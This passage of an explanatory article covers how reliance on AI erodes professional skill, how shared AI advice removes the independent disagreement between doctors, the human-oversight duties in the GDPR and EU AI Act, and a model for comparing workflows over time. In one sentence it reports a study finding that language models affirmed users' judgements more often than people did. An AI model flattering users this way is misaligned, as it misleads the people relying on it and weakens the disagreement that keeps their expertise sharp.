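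The surgeons' old skill became less important because a new technique handled the same emergencies. But when an AI fails on a rare disease, it doesn't leave doctors with another way to diagnose it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that must decide how much skill to keep in reserve as an improving AI leaves people with less practice. The firm can deliberately give people practice. The oil company Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular spells of work without AI for people who supervise agents. A hospital that did the same would lose less of the AI's help than one that stopped using it altogether.

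### What happens when everyone consults the same AI?

Using an AI can make each member of a group more accurate but their majority answer less accurate. Suppose three radiologists each read scans correctly 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Their majority answer is right 97% of the time. If all three instead adopt the answer of the same AI, which is right 95% of the time, each radiologist improves by 5 percentage points, but the majority answer is now right only 95% of the time.

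The patient also loses the warning that a disagreement between doctors provides. When the three radiologists worked separately, a mistake by one of them usually made them disagree. Now that they all follow the AI, they agree on every scan, including the 5% it gets wrong. Their agreement looks to the patient like confirmation from three doctors, even though all three are repeating the AI's opinion.

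Shared influence matters even when no answer is wrong. The agents in the coin-flip trial nearly always favoured the same options when they weren't assigned a preference. Heydari describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI suggestions improved individual writers' stories but made them more alike. Turning the suggestions off doesn't necessarily restore the variety, because people may keep thinking in the ways the AI suggested.

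People who ask an AI may also stop asking their colleagues. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals maintain their expertise partly by disagreeing with one another. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

The argument for variety has limits. Human radiologists also share errors, so the 97% in the example is optimistic. If the AI were right 99% of the time, copying it would be more accurate than going with the majority of the three. An error that users share because they all rely on the AI can also be easier to fix, since one software update may correct it for everyone. But someone has to notice the error first, which is harder when everyone agrees. A hospital can keep some variety without giving up much by getting second opinions from people who haven't seen the AI's answer.

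### What does EU law require of human reviewers?

People affected by a decision may want somebody to answer for it, even if the AI is more accurate. Two European laws address this, but neither generally requires independent judgement.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

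Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and the grading of students. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
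- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Organisations can find the date that applies to their system in the amended text.

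Neither law defines how much judgement a reviewer must exercise. The GDPR doesn't specify how much human involvement stops a decision from being "solely" automated. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Adding a nominal human step therefore doesn't always avoid Article 22, but the court set no threshold for "strongly".

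Article 14 doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs, how many errors she must catch or whether she should judge before seeing the recommendation. It comes closest to requiring independent judgement when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

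A reviewer who approves everything could therefore appear to satisfy the rules. Spatola calls this "procedural theater" and wants agencies to test whether reviewers can still detect failures after working with a system for a long time. Banks objects that Article 14 focuses on the relationship between an AI system and one designated person, when good oversight also depends on colleagues, developers and the people affected.

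Requiring reviewers to give their own answer before seeing the AI's would create a record of what they thought, which a signature on the final decision doesn't. But if their judgement makes decisions less accurate, the people affected may prefer more accurate decisions and a good appeal process. The organisation that chose and monitors the AI could then be accountable for its decisions, and reviewers could concentrate on contested cases.

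### Can the best workflow today weaken tomorrow's?

An accuracy test on one day leaves out what the workflow does to people's skills. Heydari therefore compares workflows over time. Let Δ be the immediate gain from choosing one workflow over another, L the difference in the future value they create, γ the weight given to the future (between 0 and 1) and κ the cost of switching. Switching is worthwhile if:

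Δ + γL > κ

Suppose an AI-first workflow at a hospital would produce 4 more correct decisions per 100 this year, but the resulting loss of skill would lead to 6 fewer per 100 later. If the hospital gives later decisions a weight of 0.9, the total is 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1.4, so it should keep its present workflow even if switching is free. The total could instead be positive, since people may become better supervisors by working with AI. In practice, the later loss is difficult to estimate, and few experiments have run long enough to measure it.

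Heydari also shows how a loss of skill can look like a growing benefit from AI.

| Performance | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 90 | 85 |
| Person without AI | 80 | 70 |
| AI alone | 75 | 75 |
| Gain over the person alone | 10 | 15 |
| Gain over the better of the two | 10 | 10 |

The measured benefit to the person rises from 10 to 15, although the assisted work has become worse. Unaided skill has simply fallen faster.

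Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may similarly appear more helpful in colonoscopy trials if doctors have become worse at working without it. If doctors find adenomas in 33% of patients with AI, and their unaided rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, the apparent benefit of AI rises from about 5 percentage points to about 11, even though the detection rate with AI hasn't changed. Zhou says this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

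Taking the AI away for a day shows what people can do now, but not what they could have done if they had never used it. Neither colonoscopy study followed a group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. The Turkish experiment did have a control group without AI, so it could show that students who practised with the ordinary chatbot learned less than they would have without it.
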